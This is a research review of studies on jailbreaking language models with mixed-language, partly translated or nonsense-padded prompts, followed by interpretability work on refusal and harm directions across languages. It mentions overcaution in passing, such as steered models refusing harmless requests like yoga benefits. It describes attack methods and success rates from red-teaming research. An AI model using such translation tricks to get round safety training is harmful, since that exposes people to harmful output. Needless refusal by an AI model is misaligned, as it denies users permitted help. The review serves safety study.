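*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) is an early study of mixed-language requests. (Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The study took 315 harmful prompts that already existed in ten languages and used GPT-4o to merge the versions of each into one mixed-language prompt. The merged prompts contained about eight languages on average, and 21% of their tokens were English. The table averages the six models in the study's main results.

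| Measure | English prompts (%) | Mixed-language prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 14.2 | 30.4 |
| Responses with a refusal phrase | 97.5 | 54.2 |
| Responses relevant to the prompt | 92.8 | 74.4 |

The rows overlap because a response can begin with a refusal and then give harmful details. Across the ten models they tested, Yoo and colleagues report 46.7% more successful attacks than in English. For these six models, harmful answers more than doubled.

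Refusals fell by 43 points, but harmful answers rose by only 16. Part of the gap comes from confusion. Irrelevant responses made up 26% of the replies to mixed-language prompts, so they can account for at most 26 points of the drop in refusals. The other 17 or more points must come from relevant responses that contained no refusal phrase. Mixing languages also made harmless general-knowledge questions harder to understand, lowering the share of relevant responses from 97% to 81%.

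Yoo and colleagues also built a second set of mixed prompts from machine translations instead of human ones. Relevant responses rose to 85%, refusals rose to 62% and harmful answers fell to 26%. We would expect this if models refuse more when they understand more. However, they suspect that the human translators used more slang and indirect wording. If so, the machine translations may also have contained more obvious cues.

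*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) used a more natural mixture, in which each prompt combined English with one of ten other languages. The other language set the grammar and supplied about 60% of the text. One test set had 814 questions about widely recognized harms, and another had about 300 on subjects that are sensitive in a particular culture. The table gives harmful-compliance rates averaged over the ten languages.

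| Model | General, English (%) | General, mixed (%) | Local, English (%) | Local, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 49.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 84.7 |

These averages agree with the study's figures for individual languages, but its text gives slightly different averages for the general questions. In the text, phi-4B rises from 9.46% to 69.08%, Mistral rises by 56.17 points (53.8 in the table), and Llama rises by 22.57 points (21.2 in the table). These differences are too small to matter. The English rates on the general questions all correspond to whole numbers out of 74, but most of the mixed-language rates don't, so the researchers may have calculated the two differently.

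The effect varied a lot by language. Llama's harmful compliance on the general questions rose by only 6 points in some languages and by 47 in another. The judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with native speakers on 17% to 20% of a sample in Hindi and Bengali. An error of that size can't explain the increases of more than 50 points, but it makes Llama's average increase less certain.

### Do the alarming words lose influence?

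Banerjee and colleagues argue that mixing languages makes the alarming words less influential. To measure this, they scored each word's influence on the output with integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods that Yuan and colleagues applied to XSB. They then ranked the words in each prompt and compared each English word with its counterpart in the mixed version:

loss of influence = 1 / (rank in the English prompt) − 1 / (rank in the mixed prompt)

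A positive score means the word became less influential. A word that drops from first place to fourth scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and one that drops from fifth to tenth scores 1/5 − 1/10 = 0.1. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes among the top few words.

Alarming words tended to lose influence when the English question got a harmless answer and the mixed version got a harmful one. In one example, the influence of the word for "destruction" fell from 0.92 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both answers were harmful or both were harmless, the words' influence changed little.

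This pattern doesn't show that the loss of influence caused the harmful answers. The method measures how much each word contributed to the response the model gave, and the two responses differ in kind only in the first group. A reply that objects to a prejudiced question probably depends more on the offensive words than a reply that goes along with it does. The change in the answer could therefore have caused the change in the scores.

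The mixed prompts also can't show whether hiding the alarming words matters most, because most of each prompt was in another language. A further test on Mistral came closer to answering this. The researchers used a toxicity classifier to find the words that contributed most to each English question's toxicity score, and translated only those. In another version, they translated fairly neutral words instead.

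Translating the most toxic word produced a harmful-compliance rate of 28% for Bengali and 51% for Spanish, compared with 64% and 76% for fully mixed questions. Translating a second toxic word lowered the rates to 18% and 39%. Translating neutral words gave an average of 64% to 65% across the ten languages, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions. The trigger-word hypothesis predicts the opposite pattern. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context of a toxic word does more to prevent harmful answers than the word itself.

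There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. In both versions, the researchers told the model to answer in a mixture of languages, but they report no results for an unchanged English question with the same instruction, so the instruction alone could have produced much of the 64%. They also measured harmful content rather than refusal. Many of the questions use an insult for a group of people, and a response that repeats the insult is likely to be rated harmful. Translating the insult into a milder word could lower the rating without making the model more cautious.

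To isolate the harmful words, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, had GPT-5.4 write a harmless version of each of 385 harmful prompts. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence became a request for one encouraging peace. They then translated only the words that differed between the two versions and left the rest in English. They did this in 18 languages with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

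For three of the five languages with the least training data, Llama failed to refuse 46% to 85% of the partly translated prompts and Aya failed to refuse 42% to 62%. When the researchers translated the whole prompt, Llama failed to refuse about 80% on average across all five languages, and Aya about 35%. So Aya may refuse less often when only the harmful words are in an unfamiliar language, perhaps because it still understands the rest.

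These results show that translating the harmful part is often enough to prevent a refusal. They don't show that this works better than translating the same amount of text elsewhere, because the experiment did not include a version that translated the shared wording and left the harmful words in English. Ifebi and colleagues also counted a response as a successful attack whenever a guard model did not classify it as a refusal. They excluded garbled text but did not check whether the model being tested had understood the request.

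### Translating one component at a time

In October 2026, Zhou, Yao and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They divided each harmful request into a request phrase, which specifies what the assistant should produce, and the harmful content. In "write a script that exploits software flaws", the request phrase is "write a script" and the harmful content is "exploits software flaws". Each component could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine configurations. The few words linking the components stayed in English.

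Three language models marked where each component began and ended, and the researchers kept a request only if at least two agreed. A machine translator then translated each component separately, and no language model rewrote the result. Another model checked that every version kept the original purpose. Of 300 sampled requests, 190 passed in all nine configurations. No copyright requests and only three chemical and biological ones remained, so the results provide little evidence about those subjects.

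The main comparison translates exactly one component in each version:

swap = refusal rate with the request phrase translated − refusal rate with the harmful content translated

A positive number means that translating the harmful content lowered refusal more, as the trigger-word hypothesis predicts. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Refusal, all English (%) | Spanish swap (points) | Chinese swap (points) |
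|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4 | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4 | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The researchers planned the Gemini and DeepSeek comparisons in advance and applied a correction, because running several tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The corrected p-value for each of the three 5.3-point results was 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With labels from a second judge, the two Spanish results fell below the threshold, but the Chinese one didn't. The evidence for these effects is borderline and depends on small numbers of requests. With Spanish translations, Gemini refused 12 requests only when the request phrase was translated and two only when the harmful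 content was.

In averages over more of the configurations, translating the harmful content lowered refusal by 6 to 8 points for Gemini in both languages and for DeepSeek in Spanish. These effects remained statistically significant after correction for all 46 tests. Translating the request phrase lowered refusal by only 1 to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so they treat those comparisons as exploratory. Mistral's Spanish result still stayed significant after correction for the twelve main tests across all four models. By the second judge's count, Mistral refused 88.9% of the requests in English and 88.4% with the request phrase in Spanish, but only 76.3% with the harmful content in Spanish. The first judge counted harmful answers to 11.1%, 11.6% and 22.6% of the requests, respectively, so the extra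 non-refusals were not just muddled replies.

GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every configuration. Its high starting rate couldn't have hidden a large decrease, so this is evidence that the model's refusals don't require English trigger words, though they could still depend on Spanish and Chinese ones. DeepSeek's results might differ between the two languages because its developer, a Chinese company, included more Chinese in its safety training, but nobody has tested this.

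The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the translated parts differed in length. In Chinese, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the request phrase 6.1, so translating the harmful content changed more than twice as much text. This could explain at least part of the difference. An earlier pilot had an even bigger imbalance because it translated an extra phrase at the end of some requests along with the harmful content. On those requests, translating the harmful content raised Gemini's harmful answers by 13 points more than translating the request phrase did. On the others, there was no difference. The two groups contained different requests, and the result depended on how the researchers combined repeated answers, but the pilot led them to translate the same number of phrases in each version of the main study. Matching the number of characters or words would be a useful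 next step.

Failure to understand doesn't seem to explain Gemini's results. In a separate chat, the researchers asked Gemini to state both components of each prompt, and it did so correctly for 70%. Among requests that Gemini understood in both versions being compared, the swap was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, close to the original 5.3. This check is imperfect because translation affects which requests Gemini understands, and the remaining ones may be unusually simple.

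Swaps had no clear effect in the same nine configurations of 50 harmless questions from XSTest, with differences between −8 and 6 points. Fifty questions are too few to show whether the effect is specific to harmful requests.

### Mixed-language speech and meaningless words

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, June 2026) tested nine models that accept speech directly, using spoken versions of 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones. Each recording was in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish, or in a mixture of two of these. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which neither refuse nor address the request.

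In a second experiment, the researchers surrounded the alarming words with invented ones that sounded plausible but meant nothing. All the original words stayed in place, and native speakers checked that a listener could still recover the request. The last three rows of the table give results for these recordings, averaged over all the single-language and mixed-language versions.

| Harmful speech | Refused (%) | Deflected (%) | Harmful answer (%) |
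|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| English mixed with another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |
| All recordings, no invented words | 76.2 | 5.4 | 18.4 |
| Invented words at 10% of original length | 72.1 | 7.6 | 20.3 |
| Invented words at 30% | 65.6 | 11.9 | 22.5 |
| Invented words at 50% | 63.4 | 11.9 | 24.6 |

Mixing English with another language hardly affected refusal. Mixing two non-English languages lowered it by 12 points compared with speech in one language, about as much as the highest level of invented words did. English may help because safety training includes more of it, but the recordings with some English also contain fewer words unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on English.

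The simplest trigger-word account has trouble explaining the effect of the invented words, because a model that refused whenever it recognized a particular word should be unaffected by nonsense nearby. The nonsense might affect a model that combined each word with its surroundings, or one that misidentified the alarming word. At the lowest dose, models replaced 57% of the invented words with real ones when asked to identify them, so they clearly weren't recognizing the recorded words perfectly. The researchers inserted invented words only around alarming ones, so we don't know whether nonsense elsewhere would have had the same effect.

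Ceccatelli and colleagues used the harmless requests to check for loss of understanding. Models complied with 70.9% of these in one language but only 55.7% in two languages other than English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. The models evidently understood less, yet harmful answers rose by 4.5 points. Loss of understanding alone should have made harmful answers less common, because a model that misunderstands a request can't easily give a relevant harmful answer.

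These figures imply that refusal of harmless requests rose slightly, from about 24% to 28%, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 points. The gap between the two shrank from about 57 points to 42. So the models became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just less likely to refuse.

General ability didn't guarantee safety either. Voxtral answered 72.9% of the spoken mathematics questions correctly but gave harmful answers to 48.3% of the harmful requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 97.9% and 4.8%. Each mathematics question was in one language, so these scores don't measure how well a model understands speech that mixes languages.

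Hiding a word by changing its characters raises the same problem, because the model must reconstruct the word before either its usual associations or its meaning can affect whether the model refuses.

### Failing to understand or failing to refuse?

A study that labels each response only as a refusal or not will count confused responses as safety failures. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Dahir gave four small open models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. The prompts were fully translated, but the measurement problem is the same for partial translation. Dahir sorted the responses into refusals, harmful answers and unclear text, and separately tested the models on 50 harmless Somali prompts.

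| Model | Refused in English (%) | Refused in Somali (%) | Harmful answer in Somali (%) | Unclear in Somali (%) | On topic, harmless Somali prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |

Llama failed to refuse 93% of the Somali prompts but gave harmful answers to only 12%. Its replies to harmless prompts were mostly in Somali, but only 6% were on topic. Such replies would often pass a check that looks only at the response's language. Ifebi and colleagues used such a check, and two of their three models were the same Llama and Qwen models. Their highest rates for unfamiliar languages probably include many muddled replies, although this should be less of a problem for prompts that remained mostly in English.

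Qwen refused a quarter of the harmful Somali prompts, although none of its replies to harmless Somali prompts were on topic. Perhaps it recognized a few words and refused because of them. But it also refused 12% of the harmless prompts, so some of its refusals may have had nothing to do with harm.

Labelling each response only as safe or unsafe creates the opposite error, because confused answers then count as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, gave confused answers to about 30% of harmful code-mixed prompts. With only those two labels, the model would have scored 96% safe.

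Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested understanding directly in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* to separate the two kinds of failure. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to a web page containing directly harmful help. A model first decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, then wrote an answer. The researchers translated whole requests, so the experiment doesn't show which words matter, but its methods would work just as well for partial translation.

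Models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and an average of 67.4% in the other six languages, and the rate rose in every model. A model can still refuse after fetching the page, and a confused model might fetch it to find out what the user wants, so fetching isn't itself a harmful answer. But after fetching the page, the four commercial models also gave harmful answers more often in Chinese and Hindi (67.2%) than in English (46.5%).

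A general tendency to use tools more in other languages is unlikely to explain why models fetch more often for harmful requests in those languages. Nawal and colleagues tested this by replacing the harmful instructions with harmless requests for a summary. In the commercial models, fetching for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, while fetching for harmless ones stayed near 95%. The harmless rate had little room to rise, but it didn't rise at all, and the same increase in log-odds would have taken it to about 99%.

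The researchers then asked each model, without access to the tool, to summarize in English the aim of every request. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, correctly stated 99.2% of the aims when the request was in English. For requests in the four languages with the least text on the web, they got only 10% to 48% right, while the larger and commercial models got 60% to 95% right.

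In those four languages, harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7% of the responses the small models wrote after fetching a page. The drop came from confusion rather than greater safety. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Leaving out copyright requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 67.9% to 71.0% on requests the models had understood and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on those they hadn't.

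The same thing happened when the request was in English but the model had to answer in another language. Nawal and colleagues had another language model classify 200 harmless responses that the small models gave in Chinese or Hindi. It labeled 40% as real refusals and 51.5% as unusable answers or complaints about the language. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were real refusals. For the larger and commercial models, real refusals made up 70% to 91% of the harmless responses, depending on the language. No human checked these classifications, and some of the vague answers counted as failures could have been indirect refusals.

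Confusion is a less likely explanation for the commercial models' results. Among requests for which they fetched the page in both English and another language, harmful answers were 19 to 39 percentage points more common in the other language. A model must understand at least part of a request to write a relevant harmful answer, but it may still miss how harmful the request is. *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) reports that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

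## What does a model read internally when it decides to refuse?

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal states whether it missed the harm in a request or recognized the harm and answered anyway. In some open models, the decision to refuse seems to depend on a harmfulness signal that captures much less of the request than the model has worked out. The most direct evidence for this comes from one small model, and another model of similar size gave a different result.

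### One direction for refusal

This line of research grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single activation direction largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To find candidate directions for each model, they subtracted its average activations on 128 harmless instructions from its average activations on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token (the fixed markers between a user's message and the model's reply), then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else.

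Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models refuse fewer of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and not only a correlate.

But the experiment doesn't show what normally activates this direction. Many of the harmful instructions came from benchmarks such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the direction may partly reflect AdvBench's overt cues.

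### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A year later, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to separate the two properties. They examined its states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that follow the instruction. At each position, harmful prompts that the model refused formed one cluster and harmless prompts that it answered formed another. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

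| Prompt | Closer cluster, end of instruction | Closer cluster, end of whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the first position, prompts tended to group by whether they were harmful, and at the second by whether the model went on to refuse. An over-refusing model may therefore represent a request internally as harmless before refusing it. That would fit Llama 2's odd replies to XSTest, some of which reflected the harmless meaning of the prompt.

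Each position also gives a direction. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish their effects. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

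The first of these results is more convincing. The harmfulness direction usually makes a model decline, but here it produced an affirmative word, as we would expect if it changed the model's judgement of the request. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction also produces a "No" when the request is for a bomb, which is the wrong answer. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that saying "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes a model output words associated with refusal. If so, it could produce "No" whatever the model's judgement was, and the test can't show that the judgement stayed the same.

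Harmfulness can also be distinguished from refusal in the internal states of diffusion language models, which start with a blank reply and fill it in over several steps. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the model's states at the reply positions to estimate whether a request is harmful. Its median score was 0.998 when the model complied with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. A classifier that predicted refusals would have scored the refused requests higher. However, a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the separation is incomplete.

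### More than one direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests. Others contained incomplete questions, requests beyond a model's abilities, or harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

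Adding any of them nevertheless had almost the same effect. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and Gemma refused half of each before any direction was added. With any of the 11 directions added, it refused at least 92% of both. Rates this high could hide differences between the directions, but the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed more clearly in how they made the model refuse. For example, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

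When Joad and colleagues broke the states down into simpler features, they found a small core shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger set tied to particular styles or subjects. The 2024 direction therefore looks more like a shared control over whether a model refuses than a complete representation of refusal. Strengthening this direction makes a model refuse almost anything, so it is a poor guide to why the model refuses when nobody interferes.

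### Moral content and refusal during training

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) compares refusal with moral judgement to find out what the decision to refuse depends on. It covers four open models but concentrates on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, releases copies saved at many stages of training.

Reblitz-Richardson first located moral content in the model by comparing morally loaded text with neutral text, such as a story about a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist and one about a driver who only slows down for traffic. The comparisons came from three datasets of stories, fables and everyday statements, and each dataset gave one direction. The "moral subspace" contains all combinations of these three directions.

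This subspace formed during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After 1,000 steps, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its final pretrained form, and the similarity reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757, and later training left it almost unchanged.

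Refusal developed differently. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. Random directions with matching statistics reached 0.07 only 5% of the time, so the pretrained model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Measurement noise can't explain the low similarity, because separate halves of the prompts gave nearly identical directions.

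Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content. The 0.757 is a fairer comparison because it also covers the change from pretrained model to assistant. The gap is still large, which suggests that training after pretraining built most of the refusal decision. The pretrained model may still have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and may sometimes have refused. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which pretrained models already refused to a substantial degree, which suggests that later training partly strengthens mechanisms that already exist.

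### The interchange test

The central experiment measures which parts of a model's internal state affect the decision. It works as follows.

1. Take two requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. An illustrative pair asks for help embezzling from an employer and for help handling the employer's money honestly.
2. Run the model on both and save its internal states.
3. Run one of them again, replacing its internal content with the corresponding content from the other.
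4. At the last token before the reply, measure how far the swap moves the state along the refusal direction. Separately, measure movement along a direction that distinguishes approval from disapproval in moral judgements.
5. Repeat the swap, but exchange only the part of the content that lies along the k strongest directions of moral content.

The result is a ratio:

transfer(k) = (movement when only k moral directions are swapped) / (movement when everything is swapped)

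A transfer of 1 means those k directions account for the whole effect of the swap, and 0 means they account for none of it. In the first 23 pairs, for instance, a full swap moved the state by 0.083 along the refusal direction. Swapping only the three-direction moral subspace moved it by 0.028, about a third as far, and swapping three random directions moved it by less than 0.001.

Reblitz-Richardson then added 19 new pairs, making 42. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

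| Moral directions swapped | Refusal transfer | Moral-judgement transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Moral directions beyond the first three had no further effect on refusal but continued to affect moral judgement. Swapping a single harm direction, calculated from harmful and harmless requests, gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and makes little use of the model's broader moral content.

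The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, something else accounts for the rest, and the experiment doesn't identify it. It could be aspects of harm that one direction can't capture, or it could be topic or wording.

It is also uncertain whether transfer differs between judgement and refusal. In a direct comparison, transfer was 0.21 higher for judgement, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to settle the question. The 19 new pairs were inconclusive on their own and tested only refusal, because the judgement figures come from pairs common to both runs.

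Another experiment in the study suggests that moral judgement has some influence on refusal after all. OLMo-3 refused 62 of 100 harmful requests, and 74 after Reblitz-Richardson erased the judgement direction at one layer. Erasing random directions had no effect. Moral judgement may feed into the decision, or the erased direction may only lie close to something that does.

### Other models give different answers

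In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal used moral content broadly. Transfer was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, but refusal transfer was 0.59 when only the harm direction was swapped. These figures come from layer 12, a partly discretionary choice. At the same layer, OLMo-3's transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a smaller gap than the main result suggests for that model.

Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. Its refusal transfer was 0.54, above the 0.38 for the harm direction alone, but the difference from judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. Reblitz-Richardson treats the Qwen result as unresolved because only 19 pairs were usable.

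The evidence for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. Its decision also depended on the content of its reasoning, since it refused in all seven cases where Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument there that a harmless request was dangerous. In such a model, an interpretation of the whole request can affect refusal through the written reasoning, even if the final step uses a narrow signal.

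OLMo-3 may be unusual. On a series of similarly worded requests that ranged from planning a household budget to laundering money, it refused no more than 17% at any level of severity. Llama refused nine out of ten harmful requests in a comparable test, so it may better represent assistants that refuse reliably. None of the four models has more than about 20 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models could differ from all of them.

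Comparing Llama with OLMo-3 also shows why the angle between two directions is weak evidence. At the last token before the reply, the cosine similarity between the refusal and judgement directions was 0.08 in Llama and 0.10 in OLMo-3, but the interchange test gave opposite results for the two models. Two directions can be at right angles even though earlier layers use one property to compute the other.

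### Between a keyword and full understanding

A narrow harm signal is a single number, but a model may need to interpret a whole request to calculate it. The signal evidently reflects more than keywords, because when models wrongly refused harmless prompts, the prompts' representations at the end of the instruction still tended to lie near those of other harmless prompts. Even Zhang and colleagues' word-sensitivity direction, which was built from isolated words, depended on the whole prompt.

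The signal still falls well short of full understanding, because a single harm score can't capture who would be hurt, how the harm would happen and whether the user has a good reason to ask. A decision based only on that score will treat two requests with the same score alike, even if they differ in these ways. The model may represent the differences elsewhere and use them when someone asks for a moral judgement.

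This gives a third explanation for why refusals fall when a request is reworded or partly translated, besides missing trigger words and lost understanding. The model may have worked out the composed meaning, but the edit may have weakened the one part of it that the decision to refuse depends on.

The interchange test can't show how much the harm signal depends on wording. In the illustrative pair about an employer's money, the harmful request contains "embezzle" and "without getting caught", and Golchin and Wetter list the second phrase as a triggering cue. Swapping the states also swaps the effects of such phrases, along with every other difference between the requests. A better set of pairs would include harmful requests in plain wording and harmless ones in alarming wording.

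### Refusal directions in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated prompts into 13 languages. Erasing the refusal direction found with English prompts made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language where they normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90%. If refusal depended on English trigger words, the English direction should have had little effect in other languages.

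The languages evidently share a mechanism for producing refusals, but that mechanism could still respond to different trigger words in each language.

The exception was Yoruba, in which three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. In October 2026, Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score in the table measures how cleanly the model's internal states for harmful prompts separate from those for harmless ones. A score of 1 would mean two distinct clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

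| Language | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmful compliance with English direction added (%) | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in the other two languages tested. To see whether directions also transfer the other way, Ivanova erased the direction from each language in turn and allowed for high starting rates with a normalized effect:

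effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The Belarusian direction transferred well, raising compliance in English to 93%. The Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%, and the Tajik one to 33%. The Bashkir direction had an effect of −1.30 on its own language, and the Tajik direction had an effect of 0. The −1.30 looks large because Bashkir compliance had only 12 points of room to rise, and it fell by 16 points, from 88% to 72%.

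Ivanova concludes that transfer is graded, and that directions from badly aligned languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. Graded transfer is well supported for this model. The second claim is slightly too strong for Tajik, since the same formula gives the Tajik direction an effect of about 0.3 on English and 0.6 on Belarusian.

The failures may come from how the directions were calculated rather than from separate refusal mechanisms for Bashkir and Tajik. When a model almost never refuses in Bashkir, a direction calculated from Bashkir prompts may mostly capture differences other than refusal between the harmful and harmless sets. The partial success of the English direction supports this explanation.

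### Detecting harm without refusing

Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and Ivanova's separation scores fit that account. However, two other studies from 2026 found that models often detect the harm and still don't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, which they grouped by how much text each has on the web. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

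They then calculated a harm direction from the high-resource languages and scored every prompt by its position along that direction. In most languages, including many in which the model rarely refused, these scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages.

Suppose, for example, that a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, the scores are about 4 and −2. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is six points in both languages, but the model refuses the harmful ones only in English.

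If this is what happens, raising the scores should restore refusal. Adding the harm direction restored it for many prompts, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier that used 64 labelled examples from the target language to decide when to add the direction and when to erase it. This widened the gap between refusal of harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 points to 54.5. The gap is still much larger in high-resource languages, so a shift in scores is probably only part of the explanation.

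Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar disconnect in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They used 100 pairs of harmful requests and matched harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the harm directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English one. The difference between the average harmful and harmless states was at least one and a half times as large in English as in the Indian languages.

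The change that accompanied an actual refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, and it was largest in the last ones. Angles alone are weak evidence, but Kompella and Mahajan also took harmful Indian-language requests that Sarvam had answered and added the harm direction at every step as it wrote its response. The model then refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. When the harm direction was added in a single step, its effect faded within about two layers. In Sarvam, detecting harm can therefore cause refusal, but the connection seems to form while the model is writing.

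The researchers suggest that the connection might fail in some languages because a shared harm signal may pass through different parts of the model in each language. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. In the middle layers, the experts most associated with harm were often the same in English and the Indian languages, with an overlap of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last layer, the overlap was 0.03. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed the same drop in overlap, and it complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages compared with 7% in English. Because Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't write out its reasoning, the researchers couldn't use it to test the finding about when the connection forms.

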